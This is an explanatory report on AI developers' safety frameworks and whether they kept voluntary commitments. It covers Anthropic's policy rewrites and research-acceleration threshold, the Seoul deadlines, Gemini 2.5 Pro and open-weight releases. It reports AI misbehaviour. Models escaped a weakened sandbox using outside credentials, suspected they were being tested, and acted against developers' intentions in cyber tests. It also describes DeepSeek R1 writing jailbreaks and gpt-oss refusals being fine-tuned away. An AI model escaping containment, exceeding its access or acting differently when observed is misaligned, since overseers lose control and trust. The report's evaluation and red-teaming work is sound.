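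The rewrite introduced Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. A Roadmap sets public goals for better safeguards. Anthropic grades itself on these goals but does not treat them as firm commitments. In a Risk Report, due every three to six months, Anthropic describes how dangerous its models are with their safeguards and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. Outside experts must review a Risk Report in some circumstances.

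Anthropic kept some promises to delay, but made them depend on its competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the text in force from July, applies them only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. They cover two situations:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It may drop the delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
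- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies if a rival is close behind and has weak safeguards, the situation Anthropic most wanted to prepare for. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to plan for. It argued that a careful company that stopped alone would let the least careful ones set the pace and would lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models. It said it would still strongly consider pausing in other cases, which leaves the decision to the company at the time.

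Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic gave further reasons in its own account of the February change. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but its test results were too ambiguous to make that case, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness. A single company might also be unable to build some of the safeguards for the higher levels. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

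Anthropic said it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have defeated the purpose. Dropping the promise openly was better in this respect because readers can see what was dropped, whereas a weak definition of ASL-4 would have left the promise formally intact.

Critics said Anthropic had dropped a rule just as it began to constrain the company. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* calls the pause promise the only commitment in the 2023 policy that limited what Anthropic could do, and the rest a description of process. According to thezvi, Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, listed the change among his reasons for doubting Anthropic's safety claims. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and pointed to costly decisions Anthropic had made for safety, including months of delay before it made its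 powerful Mythos models generally available. Those decisions are evidence that the company will accept losses for safety, but they do not answer Calvin's complaint that it is no longer required to.

The dates give the critics some support. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for AI research, but admitted that crossing it was increasingly hard to rule out. It rewrote the policy two weeks later. According to Amodei, Anthropic also first had Mythos-class models that month. Anthropic explained that it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels, whose requirements it might be unable to meet alone. It evidently expected that the old rule would eventually require it to stop, and removed the rule before that happened.

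This does not show that Anthropic would otherwise have had to halt that month, because no public evidence shows that it had a model over a threshold without the matching safeguards. The critics are therefore broadly right but slightly early on the date. Anthropic dropped the rule when it expected the rule to constrain it, before any known case in which the rule did.

Anthropic partly offset its greater freedom by disclosing more. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi admits to having been wrong to doubt the new reports, since Anthropic reveals alarming facts that it did not have to publish. Disclosure also lets outsiders find fault. METR (2026) reviewed the first Risk Report's section on AI research and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its models. METR objected to the small sample and the framing of the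 questions, and cited its own earlier research showing that answers to such surveys tend to be poorly calibrated.

### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

AI systems can help build their successors. If that makes progress much faster, every other danger may arrive before anyone has prepared for it. Researchers call the extreme form recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of models speeds up work on the next. Anthropic has had a threshold for this since October 2024, and has reworded it repeatedly:

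| In force from | What would meet the threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | At a lower level, a model that can fully automate entry-level AI research; at a higher one, a dramatic acceleration in scaling |
| February 2026 | AI progress that compresses two years at the pace of 2018 to 2024 into one |
| April 2026 | The same doubling, with a clarification that it refers to the abilities of AI and not to researchers' productivity |
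| July 2026 | A doubling of the overall pace; AI that only offsets a slowdown from other causes does not count |

The July text gives an example of what doubling the speed of progress means. If developers use three times as much computing power in an ordinary year and their methods become three times as efficient, the effective increase is 9-fold. Two ordinary years would give 9 × 9, or 81-fold, so progress at double speed means an 81-fold increase in one year, which twice as much research effort would not necessarily achieve.

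Anthropic compares the current pace with the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. The threshold also requires that automation plausibly caused a substantial part of the increase and that the trend looks likely to lead to still greater acceleration. Alternatively, a model can meet the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

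Anthropic had a real ambiguity to fix in April, when readers pointed out that "doubling" could mean two things. The July change is more contestable because it excludes a case in which AI makes research much faster than it would otherwise be but the overall trend stays flat. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend might continue, and that it wanted to catch the start of runaway improvement. But a company in that position would depend heavily on its models for research, and its progress could accelerate sharply if whatever else was slowing research went away.

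Anthropic published its next Risk Report in August, about five weeks after the July revision. The company concluded that the threshold was still unmet but, as SiliconANGLE reported, was "less confident in this assessment" than before. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* adds that the company's clearest tests no longer registered improvements because models had reached the top of the scale.

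The same report also applied a threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons that Anthropic had reworded in May. The old version covered AI that could "significantly help" certain attackers, and the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The Next Web notes that Anthropic thinks its models may significantly help such attackers but do not meet the new threshold. Anthropic says the new wording describes the real danger better. That may be true, but Anthropic made the change when its models may already have met the old threshold.

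*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) summarises METR's later review of the August report's section on AI research, for which METR had access to the unredacted text. Anthropic had written publicly that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. METR calculated that figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view.

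The uncertainty is much wider than the gap between 1.97 and 2. In a broader investigation published in November, METR estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at roughly twice their pace between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to research, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the investigation that Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, so an outsider with access only to released models would have seen less of the acceleration.

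Anthropic reached its own positive finding in a document for investors. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and, as Saini and Wang, in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*, reported, it unveiled its prospectus on 26 October. Zinner compares three versions of one paragraph on research speed:

- On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
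- On 2 November it added that this had already occurred in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It had not yet designated any current model as exceeding it, as UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* also relates.
- On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

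Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest and most capable model for cybersecurity work, is dated one day before the last of these. In it, Anthropic found that the model had not met the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. The two findings are compatible because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. The company can therefore expect its next models to double the pace without having seen the current one do so.

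The card's finding is still open to doubt. thezvi rejected it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, noting that METR had estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 times only a few days earlier. METR's figure was for a newer internal model, but thezvi considers the two models close in ability. Another reason for doubt is that the threshold measures how fast the company's models improve over time, which cannot be determined by assessing Mythos 5.2 alone.

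Anthropic based its finding on expectations, as one would hope from a company that sets its rules first. Benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind them is finished, so a developer that waits for them will always act late. However, nobody else can check Anthropic's forecast. The company has not said publicly which future models it means or how much faster it expects them to make research, and METR reports that redactions prevented it from communicating some of the forecasts.

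Anthropic could reach this threshold without having to slow down. The 2025 policy required adequate safeguards before Anthropic trained or deployed models beyond the threshold. The 2026 policy instead contains plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for misconduct by staff or models, to study extreme forms of security, and to test its models' goals and behaviour more systematically. Anthropic's remaining promises to delay apply only if there is clear evidence that it is well ahead, or strong evidence that all its rivals are safe. Amodei says the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, which makes the first condition unlikely to be met.

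Zinner found no separate announcement of the finding in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company wrote in the prospectus that it was still evaluating the implications. It had already disclosed on 2 November that it was considering a further change to the policy to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models.

### The delay of November 2026

Anthropic did slow down twenty days later, although no rule required it. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports the steps Amodei announced on 30 November. The company delayed pre-training (the long first stage of training) of its next frontier model from November to January. It assigned more than 100 employees to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. It also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and had fixed over 18,000 security flaws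 in its internal systems.

The delay was a change of course. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company was not slowing development broadly. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the October prospectus as meaning that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators unilaterally but would otherwise slow down only along with the rest of the industry. Amodei put the delay at six weeks or more and called that substantial, given how close together the leading companies are. Anthropic had justified the February rewrite by citing the danger of stopping alone, but it evidently came to think it could accept a short delay on its own.

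Amodei said that no safety or security incident, or credible concern that one had occurred, had prompted the decision. He presented it as a step towards a higher standard. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, but argues that AI companies must now slow down enough to proceed safely.

Some evidence supports him. Anthropic's most recent tests had shown an improvement in the behaviour that caused trouble earlier in the year. The company gave its models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of cases, compared with 39% for Mythos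 5. The new model also suspected that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. Even so, if Anthropic had been reacting to a fresh failure, its figures would probably have been worse.

Events in the preceding months make the word "proactive" less convincing. In August Anthropic had raised, from "very low" to "low", its estimate of the risk from models acting against their developers' intentions. In its September system card for Mythos 5.1, it attributed the change to recent disclosures about how its models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, some of which had reached real organisations' systems. It also said it was more uncertain than before. METR then found that the pace of progress had nearly doubled, and Anthropic declared its own threshold met.

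Amodei's statement could still be accurate, because it concerns what prompted this particular decision. The threshold finding is more likely than the incidents to be the immediate cause, since the delay addresses the danger it describes, that of models improving faster than safeguards. But incidents had already raised the company's estimate of the risk, and that estimate is part of the case for a higher standard. The delay came before the next model existed, when Anthropic's current models had already accelerated research and misbehaved. The delay is voluntary, so Anthropic can decide when it ends.

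The most novel of the November measures is a 14-day waiting period. After training each model that advances the state of the art, Anthropic will experiment with keeping it out of research on more capable successors for that time. Staff may still use the model for security and safety work during the wait, once the company has cleared it for internal use. Unlike most of the commitments in this history, which took effect when customers got access, this one takes effect inside the company, at the point where a model could begin to speed up development of the next.

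Anthropic is trying a two-week period, which leaves little time to discover a subtle problem, particularly in a model that recognises when it is being tested. Amodei said the company might extend the period, and he wants legislation to require 60 to 90 days for every frontier developer.

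## The White House and Seoul promises, and who kept them on time

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their frameworks for themselves, but the leading developers also made promises to governments, first to the White House in July 2023 and then at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to test models before release, report publicly on what they found, and publish a safety framework by February 2025. Most of the large American developers met that deadline, some by only a few days. They were less reliable about publishing reports on individual models, for which neither set of promises gave a deadline.

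### What the companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first set of promises on 21 July 2023. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments, two of which bear directly on releases. The companies promised to have their own staff and outside experts red-team every major new model for dangers such as help with biological weapons, hacking and self-replication. They also promised to publish a report on every significant new release, covering its safety evaluations, its main limitations and the adversarial tests that informed the decision to release it.

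The document describes a duty to make products safe "before introducing them to the public", but it gives no date for the reports. Commitments about particular models apply only to models more powerful overall than any then released, and the text lists GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the released models. The promises came almost eight months after ChatGPT and left out everything already on sale. Fortune (2023) noted that some of them called for third-party oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

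Four major developers went further that November at the UK's AI Safety Summit, agreeing to government testing of their systems before deployment. By late April 2024, three of the four had not given the UK's AI Safety Institute the promised access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

The Seoul commitments followed on 21 May 2024, signed by sixteen companies from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains the full text. The companies promised to assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also promised to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how they would stay below them, and in extreme cases not develop or deploy a model at all. Finally, they agreed to explain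 publicly how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders took part in assessing the risks.

Unlike the White House text, the Seoul text had a deadline. Each company had to publish its safety framework by the next summit, which France held in Paris in February 2025, so outsiders could easily check whether it had done so. But the deadline applied only to publishing the framework, so a signatory could keep releasing models without one for almost nine months and still be on time.

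### What a safety framework contains

A developer begins by choosing the dangers it will plan for. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that developers most often choose biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Magic adds a model's ability to copy itself.

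The developer then says how much ability is too much. Microsoft, for example, rates the danger from weapons on a four-level scale much like OpenAI's. At the lowest level, a model refuses to help or repeats what is already public. How much a model helps an attacker depends on what the attacker could have done without it, and developers choose different baselines. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, while Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. The release of similar models might therefore make a model more acceptable under Meta's rule, because its ability would no longer be unique, but not under OpenAI's, because the baseline stays at 2021.

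In seven of the twelve frameworks, developers promise to test for the full range of a model's capabilities. OpenAI, for example, tests versions without safeguards. In nine of the frameworks, developers say when or how often they will test.

The last part sets out the response. Eleven frameworks include measures to protect model weights from theft, and nine set conditions for halting a deployment. All twelve mention some form of accountability, such as a board or an outside reviewer.

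Some of the twelve barely fit this description. Cohere's framework, for example, covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory results and insecure code. These are serious harms, but not the catastrophes that Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their frameworks to prevent. A count of published frameworks does not reflect this difference.

### How long each company took

One way to test the claim that rules come first is to count the days between a company's first widely used AI product and its first framework. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* 383 days later, on 18 December 2023. The other figures are rounded to the nearest ten.

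| Company | First product or model at scale | First safety framework | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | 18 December 2023 | 383 |
| Anthropic | Claude, March 2023 | 19 September 2023 | about 190 |
| Google | Bard, March 2023 | May 2024 | about 420 |
| Meta | Llama 2, July 2023 | February 2025 | about 570 |
| Microsoft | Bing Chat, February 2023 | February 2025 | about 730 |
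| xAI | Grok, November 2023 | Draft in February 2025, final text in August 2025 | about 460 to the draft, 660 to the final text |

All six companies released first and published a framework later, so on this layer of governance the critics have the order right.

The figures cover only published frameworks. OpenAI already had content rules, filters and the joint review board with Microsoft during the 383 days before it published its framework. Microsoft has the longest gap in the table, even though it shared that board.

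The count also doesn't show that OpenAI's framework came too late for the dangers it covers. The framework was in place before OpenAI's models came close to one of those dangers. *Common Elements* reports that OpenAI had already rated o1 "medium" when it found that versions of its research tool, deep research, without added safeguards were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

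The result also depends heavily on which release one counts from. Counting from the private trial of GPT-3 in June 2020 gives OpenAI about three and a half years, while counting from GPT-4 gives it nine months. Launch dates also distort comparisons between companies. OpenAI's figure is about 190 days higher than Anthropic's, but only 90 of those days are due to Anthropic publishing sooner, and the rest are due to Claude launching later.

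Developers that launched later also had less excuse for not having a safety framework. OpenAI had no published framework to copy when it released ChatGPT, but Anthropic's had been public for more than a month when xAI released Grok.

### Who met the Seoul deadline

Four more companies joined the original sixteen, and Montreal AI Ethics Institute puts the total at 20. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what each had published by December 2025. Set against the Paris deadline, the record looks like this:

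- On time: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Naver and Magic, which had frameworks before 2025, and Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and G42, which published in February 2025 as the summit approached or opened.
- On time only with a draft: xAI, which finished its framework in August.
- Published, with an uncertain date: NVIDIA.
- Published something else: IBM, which summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, whose framework covers AI that runs on its devices.
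- Nothing by December 2025: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

The cluster of frameworks in February 2025 is good evidence that the deadline had an effect. Meta and Microsoft had sold or released AI models for well over a year without a framework, then both published one within days of the agreed date. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks can't be credited to Seoul in the same way, because they already existed when the companies signed. Google published its framework days before the Seoul summit, so the summit may have sped it up.

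The other companies faced few consequences for missing the deadline. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework in mid-2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Mistral may have an unpublished one, because it has signed the European Union's code of practice, under which companies give regulators a framework. That would still fall short of its Seoul promise to publish one.

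A company can also publish its framework on time but be late to put it into practice. The index tracks each company's progress in implementing its own framework. Anthropic reported that most of its policies and safeguards were fully operational, and the index gives the same status for Meta. It lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as "implementation in progress", more than two years after OpenAI published its first version. Some unfinished work is unavoidable, because companies keep revising their frameworks and each new version adds more to implement.

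### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, described this as an apparent violation of promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* called the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory" and noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and even Meta had published system cards with their new models.

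About three weeks after the release, Google published a model card, its name for a system card. It was six pages long, and an expert on AI governance told Fortune it was "meager" and "worrisome". On 28 April Google added that outside testers had examined the model, but didn't name them.

Google said the March release was "experimental", according to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI. Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate", and that a more detailed technical report would follow when the final version became fully available.

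The promises support part of that defence. Under the White House commitments, Google promised a report on each significant new public release but set no deadline, and it did publish one. The Seoul text requires a company to assess risks before deployment but doesn't require it to publish the assessment by then. Google had carried out safety evaluations before the card came out, and PauseAI itself accuses the company only of breaking the spirit of that clause.

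Calling the model "experimental" is a weaker defence. The White House text refers to public releases and makes no exception for trial versions. The public could use Gemini 2.5 Pro from March, so any risks it posed began then. If the duty to report started only when a company declared a model finished, the company could delay reporting for as long as it liked by keeping a popular model in preview. A preview can be a sensible form of staged release if few people have access and the company is ready to withdraw the model, but it is a poor reason to withhold test results from the people taking part.

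PauseAI has a better case on the Seoul clause about outsiders, in which Google promised to explain how, if at all, governments took part in its assessments. Google could have kept that promise with one sentence saying that they did not, but PauseAI says it didn't answer even when reporters asked. The forum post *60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge* cites TIME's finding that the UK's institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, received the model only after its public release.

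On 29 August, PauseAI published an open letter signed by 60 British parliamentarians from several parties, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, TIME reported. The signatories said the March release "sets a dangerous precedent". They wanted Google DeepMind to clarify its commitments on deployment and government testing, and to publish a timetable for the safety reports on all future models, according to MLex's *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers* (2025). Google DeepMind replied that it was meeting its commitments, Nolan reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025).

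Nobody in this dispute has shown that the missing model card led to any harm. Google tested the model before releasing it but reported the results late. The delay mattered because for three weeks users and outside experts could not tell whether Google had tested the model at all.

### GPT-4.1 and shorter tests at OpenAI

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, about three weeks after Gemini 2.5 Pro, and published no system card for it. The company said this was because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

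OpenAI's reading of the promises was better than Google's, because both the White House and the Seoul texts apply only to models at or beyond the frontier, and OpenAI already offered stronger models for difficult reasoning. But each company relied on a label it had chosen itself, Google for the status of its release and OpenAI for the status of its model. Google, at least, eventually published a report.

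That same month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers days to examine new models, compared with months for earlier models. OpenAI answered that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. This explanation is probably partly right, since a computer can run thousands of standard questions overnight. It's less convincing for the kind of testing that Andrew White and others did on GPT-4 over six months, in which an expert tries one approach after another and follows up on whatever looks promising.

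Neither the White House nor the Seoul promises include a minimum testing period, so a week and six months both count as testing before release. A shorter test leaves less time to find problems and very little time to fix them before a launch date that may by then be hard to move. Staff had described the same time pressure over GPT-4 Omni a year earlier.

### What the scoring studies measure

Several groups of researchers have tried to grade the companies systematically. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments by the end of 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations. Two of the researchers independently scored each company on every indicator, using only what the company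 had published by 31 December 2024. They agreed in 75.6% of cases and settled the rest by discussion with their colleagues.

The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, scored lowest at 13%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had red-teamed for every kind of risk listed in the White House text.

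Companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only the lower figure is possible. This commitment had three indicators, and no company met all three, so the five companies that scored any points could have averaged at most 67%. The average across all 16 must therefore be under 21%.

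A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company protected its weights. The company may still have protected them, and it may have good reasons not to describe its security to potential thieves. Some high scores are just as uninformative. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because firms that make neither got full marks automatically.

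Wang and colleagues checked whether a report existed, not when it was published, so a company that published one months after a launch could score as well as a company that published on launch day. Their evidence also ends three months before the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Google's 77% can't be used to defend that release, nor does the release show that the score was wrong.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, using standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The team, which works with the AI risk management research organisation SaferAI, recorded a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 judgements. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

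Those scores are very low, but the standard is demanding. Aviation has had decades of accidents to learn from, and the researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in so young a field. A fairer standard is what AI companies have already achieved. Stelling and colleagues took the best score any company achieved on each criterion and calculated that a framework combining all of these practices would get 54%, three times the median.

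Several of their findings bear on timing. Companies tend to promise that they will develop safeguards, much as Magic promised its tests, without specifying them in advance. They also use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them, and phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as a pause. Nobody can tell whether a safeguard came before or after a model crossed a threshold if nobody can tell when the model crossed it. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

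The study covers only written commitments, so a company might do more or less than it promised and still get the same score. The researchers also assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, so a company could raise its score by adding paragraphs.

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index is broader. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, from risk assessment to information sharing. They used 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June. Five of the companies also answered a questionnaire. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

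Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ to C because its score went from 2.31 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) to 2.28 in the later edition. Between the two editions, the institute added indicators on military use and major incidents, and a new reviewer joined the panel. Reviewers also decide for themselves how much to weight each indicator.

The choice of reviewers also matters. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that several are prominent researchers and advocates with strong concerns about advanced AI. Mistral objected that the method penalises open-weight models, whose users can add their own safety controls. That may explain some of its low grade, but Mistral is still responsible for publishing its own framework, which it has not done.

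An overall grade is an especially poor measure of who kept the Seoul promise. Z.ai ranks above xAI even though xAI has published a framework and Z.ai hasn't. According to the index, Z.ai's rating largely reflects Chinese regulation. The index also relies mostly on public information, as the other two studies do, and the institute says it must assume that official company reports are truthful.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) comes closer to judging timing, concluding that work on responsible AI is growing but not keeping pace with deployment. That conclusion covers the whole field and doesn't show how late any particular company was.

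According to the Future of Life Institute's July index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. All four had agreed at Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't keep below their thresholds.

They may not have broken the Seoul commitments by doing so. The text allows companies to change their approach, including the promise to stop, as the science develops, if they explain the change publicly. Anthropic did explain its change.

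## Open-weight models, whose release cannot be undone

Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks late, but during those weeks it was running the model on its own computers. If a serious problem had emerged, it could have tightened the filters or withdrawn the model. The developer of an open-weight model gives up both options when it publishes the weights, and it cannot add later safeguards to copies people have already downloaded.

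### Why the order matters more for open weights

Most of OpenAI's safeguards on GPT-3, such as its content filter and account closures, worked only because the company ran the service. An open-weight model has only the safeguards its developer trained into it, chiefly a tendency to refuse dangerous requests, and users can train that tendency out. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, cut the refusals of OpenAI's gpt-oss almost to zero without making the model less capable. They also cite "uncensored" versions of open models that outsiders have released.

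The UK's AI Security Institute says the growing hacking ability of open models poses "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In September 2025, a Chinese standards body associated with the country's internet regulator similarly warned that open release would "complicate repairs" and make it easier for criminals to train malicious models, according to tech360.tv.

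When the danger of releasing a model is uncertain, a developer has reason to wait, because it can still release the model later but can't take it back once it's out. This argument is weaker if people can already download a similar model, because waiting then prevents little harm. The harm may also be less permanent than the release, since software companies can fix the flaws that a public model helps attackers find.

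### Llama, DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss

Meta's Llama family was the most prominent set of open-weight models until early 2025, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and Llama 3.1 in 2024, but did not publish its safety framework until February 2025, about 570 days after Llama 2.

Meta tested its models, but Wallace and colleagues, who work for a competitor, cite Llama 3 as a release whose developer estimated harm from how often the model refused unsafe requests. That test is useful to a company running a chatbot, but it is a poor guide to the risk of open weights because refusal is the safeguard an attacker would remove first.

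DeepSeek, a company based in Hangzhou, released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, also without a published framework. Outsiders found problems within weeks. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) cites two early investigations that found severe weaknesses, one by a division of Cisco with the University of Pennsylvania and one by Enkrypt AI. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that R1 gave harmful answers to a substantial share of unsafe requests and could write jailbreaks that worked on other developers' models. The paper also reports some evidence that R1 was much less safe than DeepSeek's earlier V3.

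DeepSeek gave its own fuller account in September 2025, when Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. The team added details about the model's safety in response to reviewers' comments, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. By then R1 had been downloaded 10.9 million times. DeepSeek may have run some of its tests before the release, but people who downloaded the model before the paper appeared had to rely largely on outsiders for evidence of its safety.

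The model's safety also depends on how people run it. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) rate R1's inherent safety as moderate, comparable to OpenAI's May 2024 version of GPT-4o. They rate its safety "superior" when it runs with a separate risk control system. DeepSeek advises developers who build services on open models to adopt comparable controls, but can't force them to. Without such controls, the model's safety is moderate at best, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that further training could weaken it.

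OpenAI, by contrast, had safety governance in place before its first open-weight release since GPT-2. In July 2025 it postponed the release indefinitely because, Sam Altman said, the company needed to run more safety tests (TechTarget, *China startup Moonshot AI rivals U.S. with cheap open model*). When it released two gpt-oss models in August, it had had a safety framework for more than a year and a half and had tested what the larger model might do if an attacker modified it.

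### Testing gpt-oss as an attacker would use it

Wallace and colleagues tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible by training the finished model further on a narrower set of tasks, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. They imagined an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Using OpenAI's best training methods, they removed the model's refusals and then tried to improve its abilities in biology and hacking.

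One biology test shows why the method matters. Experts score about 20% on its long questions about the stages of making a biological weapon. The version of gpt-oss that OpenAI planned to release scored zero because it refused to answer, so testing only that version would have given a perfect safety result. After malicious fine-tuning, the model scored above the experts.

The modified model did less well on other tests. It did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It beat o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on only one of OpenAI's biology tests, by one point. In outside tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it roughly matched o3 and scored about 3 to 5 points above an updated R1 with web access. The extra training hardly improved its hacking, and it solved none of the simulated networks without hints.

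OpenAI had rated o3 below the "High" threshold in its Preparedness Framework. Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the study and concluded that even the modified gpt-oss did not reach "High" in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and found that on most tests another open model already scored as well or nearly as well.

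The study may have underestimated the worst case. Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training datasets and gave the model only basic tools. They didn't try to restore the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Most of their tests were harmless stand-ins for steps in an attack. They also left out the framework's third danger, self-improvement, because they judged the model far from the threshold.

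On the other hand, the team did not fine-tune the rival open models in the same way, so it probably underestimated what those models could do and overestimated how much gpt-oss added.

The result also reflects the training methods and tools available in August 2025. Attackers can keep the weights until better methods and tools appear, and although OpenAI could repeat the test then, it could not withdraw the model. A developer of open weights therefore needs a wider safety margin than a company that can keep adjusting a hosted service. Even so, OpenAI did the relevant test before release and published enough of the method for others to follow.

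### What the Chinese commitments require

A month before it released R1, DeepSeek signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (China AI Industry Alliance, 2024) with sixteen other Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu. The companies promise to set up safety teams, define "realistic" risk baselines, red-team models before releasing or updating them, and protect data and infrastructure. They also promise to explain their models' limits and risks to the public and to do safety research.

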